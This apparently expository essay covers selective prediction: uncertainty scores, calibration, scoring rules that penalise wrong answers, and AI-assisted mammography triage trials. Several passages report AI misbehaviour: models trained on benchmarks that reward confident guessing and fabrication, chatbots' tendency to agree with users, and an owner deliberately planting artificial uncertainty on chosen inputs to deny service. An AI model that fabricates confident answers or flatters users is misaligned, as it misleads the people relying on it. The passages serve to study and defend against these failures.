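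To measure disagreement, engineers can train several networks and compare their predictions. Rabanser's method needs less computation because it trains only one network, saves copies at various stages of training, and compares their predictions. With a chatbot, a user can ask the same question several times. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of a researcher's doctoral dissertation and getting three different titles, all wrong. Comparing the answers would have exposed the problem, but not if the chatbot had given the same wrong title each time.

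Distance scores measure how far an input lies from the training examples, usually using the features the network has learned. Distance alone doesn't determine whether the model is right, since an unusual photograph of a zebra may be easy to classify and an ordinary photograph of one of two similar dog breeds may be hard. Heng and Soh therefore measure two distances, one to the training examples the model gets right and one to those it gets wrong, and score the input by the difference.

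The last signal is the confidence a model states when asked. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten bands, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). This method can be used even when a company hides its model's probabilities. But the stated confidence is itself text that the model has learned to produce, and *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbots' tendency to express high confidence in medical answers even when those answers are wrong.

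### Ranking without calibration

A model that reports 90% confidence whenever it is right and 80% whenever it is wrong would be very poorly calibrated, since none of its answers with 80% confidence are correct. Yet a selector with a threshold of 85% would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) uses this example to distinguish calibration from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

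A standard measure of ranking is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect score, like that of the model in the example, has an AUROC of 100%.

Calibration still matters for choosing the threshold. If abstaining is 0.3 times as bad as making an error, Chow's rule accepts answers that are more than 70% likely to be right, so applying it to this model's reported confidence would accept every error. The user needs a few labelled cases to find that 85% works better. If the model's confidence ranked right and wrong answers badly, no threshold would separate them well.

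Ranking errors are one of five reasons Rabanser gives for the gap between a real selector and a perfect one. The others are noise in the outcomes, the limits of the model, small samples, and slack from the implementation or distribution shift.

### Image classifiers, with and without shift

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed that a simple uncertainty score was good enough to give a useful guarantee. Their network sorted photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories, and a prediction counted as right if the true category was among the network's five best guesses. They could guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, an error rate of at most 2% on the accepted images while accepting almost 60% of all images.

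Their method tries a series of thresholds on labelled images not used in training. For each threshold, it calculates how high the true error rate could be from the errors among the accepted images. Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 images and five of the predictions are wrong. If the true error rate were 2%, five or fewer errors would occur only about once in 16,000 attempts. Even after trying ten thresholds, the user could be 99.9% sure that the true rate was below 2%. The guarantee covers new images from the same distribution.

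Heng and Soh compared a dozen or so scores on more recent classifiers, both on ordinary photographs and on test sets that mixed these with unusual images. The table gives some of their results for a version of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written descriptions. The area under the risk-coverage curve is in percent. The "remaining gap" is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, so it measures the selector separately from the classifier. (The rows for random and perfect rankings are calculated from the others.)

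| Score | Area, photographs | Remaining gap | Area, photographs and sketches | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 15.7 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 10.5 | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.62 |
| Top probability | 9.1 | 0.54 | 12.3 | 0.52 |
| Gap between top two logits | 4.8 | 0.25 | 6.8 | 0.23 |
| Difference between two distances | 4.6 | 0.23 | 7.6 | 0.27 |
| The last two combined | 4.0 | 0.19 | 6.1 | 0.20 |
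| Perfect ranking | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |

Scoring uncertainty by the gap between logits instead of the top probability nearly halves the area. This requires no extra computation because the classifier already computes both.

Adding sketches raises the area for every score but hardly changes the remaining gap. Adding photographs damaged by noise or blur has an effect that depends more on the score. When the score is the gap between logits, the area rises from 4.8 to 12.6 while the remaining gap falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.23. When it is the top probability, the remaining gap falls much further, from 0.54 to 0.33. For the scores in the table, these shifts make the classifier wrong more often without making the ranking of its predictions much worse. That is encouraging for selective prediction, but it doesn't preserve a guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, because the classifier now makes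 more errors at the same coverage.

A score called *energy*, which combines all the logits into a single number, was only slightly better than random on the photographs, with a remaining gap of 0.90. On the damaged images its remaining gap was 1.59, so using it to decide when to abstain would have been worse than abstaining at random.

The results for text were less impressive. For a small language model that classifies Amazon reviews, the top probability left a gap of 0.37 on familiar data and 0.40 under shift. The best combination of scores reduced the gaps only to 0.35 and 0.39. Distance to the nearest training examples did much worse, with a gap of about 0.7 in both cases.

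The combined score needs labelled examples to learn where the classifier goes wrong. It reduced the area to 4.0 with all the ImageNet training images, but with a thousandth of them, or about one image per category, it did no better than the gap between logits alone.

### What training does to a language model's confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns it into a chatbot, partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training damages this calibration even when it improves accuracy.

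*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation based on pre-training, which penalises a model more the lower the probability it gave to the actual next token. Correcting a systematic error in the model's confidence would reduce this penalty, so training should already have removed any such error that was easy for the model to correct. The paper extends this argument from single tokens to whole answers, counting different wordings of the same answer as one. It predicts that the model will be calibrated when it can estimate from the question alone how its answers would be distributed.

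The argument does not hold after post-training with rewards, which no longer minimises that penalty. It also does not hold for *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, because the model may not be able to predict its answer until it has worked through the steps. In the paper's experiments, calibration was poorer in both cases.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) investigates whether the chat format also contributes to overconfidence. Chatbots are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A selector might therefore attribute the answer to the user before asking the chatbot how likely it is to be right. But chatbots also tend to agree with users, so this could replace one source of overconfidence with another.

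The wording of a question can also affect a model's answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 models on rephrased questions. Rephrasing accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat version's answers. Averaging over paraphrases did little to improve the base model's calibration, which was already good for each wording separately.

Damaged calibration would matter less if models still tended to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and Plaut and colleagues found that this is largely the case. They tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. An October 2024 version of the paper covers 14 models and about 21,000 questions from five collections, each phrased in two ways. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

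But more accurate models tended to be better at assigning higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. At the low end, Falcon 7B answered 29% of questions correctly and had an AUROC of 52%, so its probabilities carried almost no information about which answers were right. At the high end, GPT-4 Turbo answered 87% correctly and had an AUROC of 86%. For the ten most accurate models, AUROC was better than chance by a statistically significant margin in 99 of 100 tests.

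These models are all old now, and the trend suggests that newer ones should rank their answers better still. But the average across the five collections hides a much weaker result on one of them, WinoGrande, which consists of sentences with a missing word, such as a name, that the reader has to infer. The models answered these questions about as accurately as the others, but their average AUROC was only 58%, compared with 67–72% on the other four collections. A hospital or company therefore has to check a selector on its own kind of question, because a score that works well on one kind can be nearly useless on another.

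### Penalising wrong answers

Part of the problem is that developers train and compare models on tests that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. The tenth allowed partial credit, but its scale could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a fabrication. When "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average, so abstaining is never the best choice.

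They propose choosing a confidence target $t$ and stating it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only above the stated confidence. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two-thirds.)

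This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam, where the loss from abstaining is $1-t$ times the loss from an error. Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties for wrong answers.

Stating the target $t$ matters because users differ in how much they mind errors. If a test hides its penalty for errors, a model that answers most questions will score best when the penalty is small, and one that often abstains will score best when it is large. With a stated target, a single model could be best at every setting by answering fewer questions as $t$ rises. Examiners can check this without asking the model for probabilities, by raising $t$ and seeing whether errors fall. The rule still treats all errors as equally bad, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

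Getting models to respond to the target has proved difficult. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), most methods that reward right answers, penalise wrong ones and allow abstention build in one fixed level of risk tolerance. Wu and colleagues had earlier put the target in the prompt, but they reported that the model did not learn to behave differently for different targets. The method in the 2026 paper directly trains models to adapt their decisions to the stated target. Another approach is to train a model to report a calibrated confidence, which separate software then compares with $t$. This requires an extra component but lets the user inspect the confidence and change the threshold later.

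Some newer tests do penalise errors. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published one, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It contains 6,000 factual questions and subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to a target of 50%. On its scale of −100 to 100, the best model at launch, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The models with negative scores would have done better by declining every question. These results are almost a year old and developers have since replaced the models, but they show how badly a capable model can do when it has to decide when to answer.

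*AbstentionBench* (2025), from researchers at Meta, tests whether models abstain from questions that have no good answer, such as those that contain a false premise, leave out essential information or ask about something nobody knows. Across 20 models, the researchers found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training concentrates. This is a further problem for selectors, because a model can rank its answers to answerable questions well and still fail to detect that a question has no answer.

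### Detectors that missed the coin

A score based on a network's internal state can't reflect something the network has learned to ignore. The clearest demonstration is the CoinRun experiment, in which an agent learned to run to the right-hand wall because the coin was always there during training. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) moved the coin to random places and let the agent ask a mentor for help. The mentor was a second agent, trained on the new levels, that chose the action whenever the first agent asked.

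The first five signals were based on the probabilities the agent gave its possible actions, such as how high the top probability was. All five helped, but most of the requests came after the agent had reached the wall, when it had usually already jumped over the coin. The agent rarely asked when it came to the coin, presumably because it was sure it should keep going right.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs called Deep-SVDD, applied both to the raw images and to the agent's internal representation of them, did somewhat better. Asking for help at random moments, at the same overall rate, clearly beat the signals based on action probabilities and roughly matched the detector. The random requests at least came early enough for the mentor to steer the agent towards the coin.

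To test whether a better selector was possible, the researchers trained two on the new levels, which couldn't be done in real use. Both did far better than the earlier methods. The selector given the raw images triggered requests for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The selector given only the agent's internal representation triggered them less often when the coin was visible, 6.1% of the time compared with 13.4%. It had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation probably didn't include the coin, because detecting the coin had never affected its reward.

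This is why the simple rule of asking for help after too long on a level could beat elaborate detectors in later tests. The time spent on a level is evidence from outside the network that something has gone wrong, even if the network can't identify the problem. A similar measure for a hospital might be how often its doctors overrule the program. But such evidence arrives late, and it is more informative about the run as a whole than about any one decision.

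### Better on average and worse for some

A good risk-coverage curve can also hide poor results for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied five image and text datasets on which models were less accurate for some groups than others. Abstaining on low-confidence inputs raised average accuracy, but it often widened the accuracy gaps between groups and lowered accuracy for some of them.

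A prediction's *margin* is the model's confidence, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Abstaining when confidence is below a threshold removes predictions with margins near zero and keeps those with large positive or negative margins. In a group where the model is usually right, most of the remaining predictions are right. But if the model relies on a misleading cue that makes it usually wrong in some group, most of the remaining predictions there are confident errors.

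Suppose 900 patients belong to a group in which the program is right 95% of the time and 100 to a group in which it is right only 40% of the time. Let the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let the program abstain when its confidence is below 1. The results are:

| | Error rate, all accepted | Error rate with abstention | Coverage with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
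| Larger group | 5% | 0.5% | 74% |
| Smaller group | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| Everyone | 10.5% | 3.8% | 70% |

The overall error rate falls by nearly two-thirds, but the program answers less often for the smaller group and makes more errors when it does answer. Jones and colleagues prove that when margins have a symmetric and suitably regular distribution, as they do here, more abstention improves accuracy in groups where the model starts above 50% and reduces it in groups where it starts below. They had more success changing the model than the selector. When they trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, abstention improved accuracy in all of them.

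A model's owner could also create such a disparity on purpose. Rabanser shows that the owner can make the model artificially uncertain about chosen inputs while keeping its accuracy high. A lender could use this to deny service to certain applicants and give the model's uncertainty as the reason. Rabanser's defence relies on checking calibration. On the targeted inputs, the model is right more often than its reported confidence implies. Auditors can detect this mismatch if their data include the affected applicants and the lender can prove that it uses the model they examined.

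### When a poor selector is worse than none

A selector is useful only if the answers it accepts are good enough to use and the answers it rejects are bad enough to discard, as the imperfect selectors in the hospital example showed.

For the exam scoring rule, let $k$ be the penalty for a wrong answer and let $o$ be the model's odds of being right, so an accuracy of 80% means $o = 4$. Suppose the selector accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. It beats both all-or-nothing rules when

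$$\frac{1-a}{1-b} \;<\; \frac{k}{o} \;<\; \frac{a}{b}$$

The right-hand inequality means that the accepted answers earn more than zero. The left-hand one means that the rejected answers would have lost points.

For example, a mediocre selector might accept 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It then meets the condition when $k/o$ is between 0.57 and 2. If the model is right 80% of the time, the selector is useful for penalties between about 2.3 and 8, or confidence targets between 70% and 89%. It is better to answer everything when the penalty is below that range and nothing when it is above.

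Plaut and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on their chat models. They chose a threshold for each model using just 20 labelled questions, deducted 2 points for each wrong answer, and recorded the score per 100 questions. A model that refused every question would score 0.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Answer everything | Use the selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 57% | −78.5 | −6.6 |
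| Mistral 7B | 57% | 64% | −29.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 69% | −25.1 | 7.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 60% | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 76% | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 86% | 60.0 | 65.2 |

The selector based on top probability beat both all-or-nothing rules for nine of the 14 models. For the other five, including the first two in the table, it was far better than answering everything but slightly worse than never answering. Llama 2 7B has odds of about 0.68, so $k/o$ is 2.9. A useful selector would have to accept right answers nearly three times as often as wrong ones, which is hard with an AUROC of 57%.

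SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo are equally accurate, but the selector adds about 25 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 8 for SOLAR, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's uncertainty ranks its answers better. Both models nearly break even when they answer everything, so $k/o$ is close to 1 and any selector that does better than chance is worth having. By the earlier argument, this is also where deciding case by case should save the most. GPT-4 Turbo has the best ranking but gains only 5 points, because it makes relatively few errors.

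A confidence target of 99% requires a much better selector, because each wrong answer loses 99 points. GPT-4 Turbo gives about 6.5 right answers for each wrong one, so its selector would have to accept right answers at more than 15 times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 86% would still make this possible, but the best threshold would accept only about 12% of all answers.

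## Medical screening: replacing the reader, discarding the model or referring unsure cases

On a benchmark, the examiner picks the penalty for a wrong answer, but in cancer screening a wrong answer is a missed tumour or a healthy woman called back for tests. Hospitals record both kinds of error and the radiologists' original decisions, so researchers can compare all three policies on the same patients.

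Clinicians usually check every output of a medical model. If the model abstained on doubtful cases, they would need to check only those. Another option when a model abstains is to wait. In an example from *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, a model can't predict how long a patient with a complicated history will stay in hospital, so a manager asks for more information or waits until the patient arrives.

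### One set of mammograms, three policies

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference reviews it if either finds it suspicious. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated handing part of one radiologist's work to a neural network. The network gives each exam a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. The software declares the exam normal if the score is below a lower threshold and suspicious if it is above an upper one. The radiologist's original decision counts for scores in between.

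The main test used 2,793 exams with cancer and 80,058 normal ones from two sites that supplied no training data. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that a reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women whose exams the reader calls normal. The last three columns apply the results to 100,000 women, assuming 600 have cancer, which is close to the German rate.

| Policy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms | Exams the radiologist reads |
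|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist decides everything | 87.2% | 93.4% | 77 | 6,560 | 100,000 |
| Software decides everything | 84.6% | 91.3% | 92 | 8,650 | 0 |
| Software decides when confident | 89.8% | 94.3% | 61 | 5,670 | under 38,000 |

Anyone who compared only the first two rows would reject the software, because it misses more cancers and raises more false alarms. Compared with referring unsure cases, rejecting the software leads to 16 more missed cancers, about 900 more false alarms and over 62,000 more readings, while accepting all its decisions leads to 31 more missed cancers and about 3,000 more false alarms.

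Most of the saved work comes from the 63% of exams that the software passes as normal. Another pair of thresholds passes 74% of exams and raises specificity to 95.9%, with sensitivity about the same as the radiologist's. A more cautious pair passes 45% and raises sensitivity to 93.3%, but specificity falls to 91.0%.

The data include only cancers that the screening programme found, so the cancers "missed" in the table are ones that one radiologist overlooked and the other caught. The simulation shows that the software could improve a single reader's results, but it can't show that the programme as a whole would find more cancers. The simulation also assumes that radiologists accept every confident decision the software makes. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and employs several of its authors.

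Sarah Verboom and colleagues ran a similar simulation in the Netherlands, in which two radiologists read every exam the software was unsure about. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the data covered 41,469 exams from 15,522 women, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings. One of the team's measures of uncertainty was highest when the software put the chance of cancer in the most suspicious region near 50%. With that measure, the software would have missed only one of the cancers found at screening, according to Healthcare in Europe. AJMC quotes the team's conclusion that referral could cut the workload by about 40% without lowering performance, even with a model less accurate than a single radiologist.

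### Learning when the clinician does better

Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds by trying out combinations on past exams. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a system called CoDoC that learns where to defer. It leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and uses only its score. For each past case it also needs the clinician's verdict and the true diagnosis, usually from a biopsy. The user chooses a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and CoDoC looks for the scores at which deferring would maximise

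$$\lambda \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{specificity}$$

Where the model predicts "normal", deferring changes the result only if the clinician says "cancer". Suppose that, at scores just below the model's cut-off, clinicians caught 8 cancers and recalled 50 healthy women. If $\lambda$ makes a caught cancer worth 10 false alarms, deferring gains 80 and loses 50, so CoDoC defers. At much lower scores, where clinicians caught 1 cancer and recalled 50 healthy women, deferring would gain 10 and lose 50, so CoDoC keeps the model's prediction. CoDoC is therefore applying the local rule with a fallback, the clinician, whose mistakes vary with the score.

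When the records contain few cancers, many thresholds fit the data equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the data across neighbouring scores before comparing the model with the clinicians. On one US dataset, it learned from only 26 cancers and still did better than either the model or the clinicians.

The largest test used exams from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. British screening also uses two readers, with a third opinion if needed. That process found 67.6% of the cancers with a specificity of 96.1%, while the model alone found 64.9% with a specificity of 93.9%. When CoDoC deferred some exams to the two-reader process, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and the number of human readings per exam fell from 2.1 to 0.7. These sensitivities are lower than the German ones partly because they count cancers diagnosed long after the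 screening.

At a different setting, CoDoC found 71.0% of cancers, but specificity fell to 95.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues count this as no worse than double reading because they allow a margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is very generous for screening, because a 5-point drop in specificity would add about 50 false alarms per 1,000 women, and the existing process recalls only 48 per 1,000 in total.

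Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh, to decide who needed a tuberculosis test. It improved on three of them but brought no significant gain over the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule existed, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and train on the test cases. Even then, it barely improved on the two programs. Their scores couldn't be used to pick out cases that radiologists would have handled much better, so accepting every prediction was close to the best policy available. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a referral system.

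### What happened in real screening programmes

A simulation can't show how radiologists behave when they know the software's assessment. The German PRAIM study put a later version of Leibig and colleagues' software into routine use at 12 sites. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged exams that it classified as normal with high confidence. If a radiologist judged an exam normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

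After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the software and 5.7 when neither did. The increase was 17.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. In the software group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other reader might have caught some of them.

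PRAIM wasn't randomised; radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the new viewer. Some used it for the exams tagged normal and switched to their old software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the software group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the comparison group. The finding that recalls didn't rise therefore depends on the statistical adjustment, although it held up in several checks.

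More than half of the additional cancers were *ductal carcinoma in situ*, an early form that has not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Follow-up over two to three years should show whether finding the early cancers prevents later ones or mainly leads to unnecessary treatment.

Radiologists in PRAIM still read every exam, including those tagged normal, so the study tested the software's confident judgments as advice. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the exams tagged normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. But the radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 exams tagged normal across both groups, and all of these would have been missed.

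The Swedish MASAI trial offers stronger evidence for a different policy. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with software support. The software scored each exam's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that software support reduced the reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29%.

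Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise in that rate, just below the 20% rise that the trial was designed to exclude. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

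The rise in sensitivity probably overstates the benefit. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so it rises even if some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with the software than without it (6.4 versus 5.0), but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The rest of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, or never. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that the trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so the results may not apply to less experienced ones.

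MASAI assigned radiologists to exams by risk instead of uncertainty. An exam with a middling score got one reader, although those may be the exams the software was least sure about. The two approaches overlap in screening, because cancer is so rare that most exams a good model is confident about are ones it considers normal. But at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram in MASAI, and the trial can't separate the effect of the triage from the effect of the marks on the images.

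Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to accepting every prediction because its software replaced one of the two readers on all exams. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. A model that never abstains can therefore be useful when a person also reads every exam.

None of these prospective studies let software clear women without a radiologist seeing their mammograms. Verboom told RSNA, a radiologists' society, "We're not there yet," but thinks screening could get to that point for some women.

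### Harder cases and the people who read them

The cost formula requires the fallback's expected loss on the exams it would receive. A radiologist's average error rate can be a poor estimate of that loss, because the software handles the easy exams. In PRAIM's software group, exams without a normal tag contained 15.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 among tagged exams. Radiologists spent a mean of 67 seconds reading each untagged exam and 39 seconds reading each tagged one. Tagged exams made up 59% of the total but, by these figures, only 46% of the reading time, so automating them would save a hospital less work than their number suggests. This estimate is rough because radiologists could see the tags, which may have led them to read tagged exams faster.

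Leibig et al. and Dvijotham et al. avoided part of this problem by using radiologists' decisions on the same exams, so their simulations include the mistakes radiologists make on difficult cases. But those radiologists read the difficult exams among many easy ones and without a model. Reading mostly difficult exams, or having a model to rely on, might affect their judgment.

PRAIM gives some evidence on whether readers rely on the model. Radiologists in the software group sent 8,032 exams tagged normal to a consensus conference, so they didn't treat the tag as final. They also rejected more than half of the alerts they saw. Nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were mistakes.

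The cancer detection rate among the tagged exams is more worrying. Readers in the software group found one cancer per 7,700 tagged exams, while readers in the comparison group found one per 4,300. We would expect this difference if a normal tag made radiologists less careful. However, the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also arise if radiologists moved the tagged exams that looked odd to them into their old viewer.

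The designers of the German software tried to limit this effect by showing an alert only after the radiologist had judged the exam normal. The normal tag appears before the radiologist decides, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that it may exploit *automation bias*, people's tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. They think this may help reduce false alarms, but the same bias could make radiologists miss cancers that the software has wrongly tagged as normal.

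Full automation would remove that temptation, since nobody would read the tagged exams, but radiologists would then read only doubtful ones. They might tire sooner, or they might concentrate better because a larger share of the exams would contain cancer. We can't tell from PRAIM and MASAI, because the radiologists in those studies also read the easy exams.

### Thresholds at another hospital

A threshold can fail at a new hospital even if the model still ranks exams well. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a model developed on other data at a US community screening centre, where its accuracy clearly fell. They retrained only the deferral rule, using local cases. With the new rule, the combined system found 56.9% of cancers, compared with 50.0% for the radiologists and 48.3% for the model alone, at a similar specificity. The rule deferred more often where the model had become less reliable than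 the radiologists.

The German thresholds transferred between hospitals more easily. Leibig and colleagues' main setting raised sensitivity by 4.0 percentage points on new patients from the original sites and by 2.6 points at the two new sites. Another setting produced a gain of 0.5 points at the original sites and a loss of 0.4 at the new ones, but neither differed significantly from zero. In PRAIM, the developers set the thresholds on older data so that the software would tag about 60% of exams as normal and flag 1.5% as highly suspicious. The actual shares were 56.7% and 1.5%.

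A software update can also change which exams a threshold selects, even when the hospital and its patients stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the program used in MASAI with a newer one on the same Norwegian exams. The MASAI version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. MASAI's rule would therefore send more of these cancers to two readers after the update. Both versions gave a 10 to about 45% of interval cancers, so the rule would send more than half of those to a single reader with either version.

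Dvijotham and colleagues report that as few as 40 local cases were enough to adapt CoDoC to the US centre. A hospital would have to choose such a small sample carefully. Only about 1.6% of exams at the US centre showed cancer, so 40 picked at random would include no cancers about half the time. Checking the result takes far more data. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 5,000 of the exams the software passes as normal show cancer, a hospital would need to follow up about 15,000 of them and find no cancers.

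## When predictions stand or fall together

The case for deciding input by input assumes that the total loss is the sum of the losses from each prediction. This is roughly true in cancer screening, because the harm from missing one woman's tumour doesn't depend on what the program decides about other women. But suppose a model drafts a mathematical proof of 1,000 steps, which is worth $V$ if every step is right and nothing if any step is wrong. A mathematician can work out any step herself at a cost of $c$, and we assume for simplicity that she never makes a mistake.

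Let $e_i$ be the chance that the model is wrong at step $i$, and assume that its errors are independent. If $A$ is the set of steps where we accept the model's answer, the expected value of the project is

$$V\prod_{i \in A}(1-e_i) \;-\; c\,(n-|A|)$$

Abstaining on step $i$ changes the outcome only if the model would have got that step wrong and every other accepted step is right. It therefore pays only when

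$$e_i \times \prod_{j \in A,\; j \neq i}(1-e_j) \times V \;>\; c$$

If each error lost $V$ regardless of the others, the condition would be $e_i V > c$. The extra factor is the probability that all the other accepted steps are right, so the best decision about one step depends on what we do at the other 999.

### Equal errors

If every step has the same error rate $e$, abstaining on $k$ of them gives an expected value of $V(1-e)^{n-k} - ck$. Each further abstention adds $eV(1-e)^{n-k-1} - c$, which grows with $k$. The expected value is therefore convex in $k$ and highest at one end of the range, so the best policy is either to accept all $n$ predictions or to abstain on all of them.

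With 1,000 steps, a 1% error rate, $V$ = 5,000 and $c$ = 1, the results are:

| Steps left to the mathematician | Chance that the proof is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.7% | −467 |
| 900 | 37% | 930 |
| 990 | 90% | 3,532 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 4,000 |

Each of the first 610 abstentions loses more than it adds, so someone who started by accepting every prediction and reconsidered one step at a time would never abstain. They would end up with 0.2 instead of 4,000.

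Treating each error as a separate loss of $V$ can also go wrong. If the proof were worth only 500, the expected loss at each step under this rule would be 5, which is more than the cost of 1 for abstaining. Following the rule would then mean abstaining on every step, at a total cost of 1,000, twice the proof's value.

Economists have found a similar pattern in the automation of work. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study production in which output depends on the product of the tasks' qualities. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may have to automate tasks in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly.

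Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an expert's output as $q\,m^k h^{N-k}$, where $q$ is her skill, machines with productivity $m$ do $k$ of the $N$ routine tasks, and novices with lower productivity $h$ do the rest. Output grows exponentially with $k$ while costs change linearly, so the best $k is either zero or the most the machines can handle. An expert who is skilled enough should use machines for every task the machines can do, even if novices work for free.

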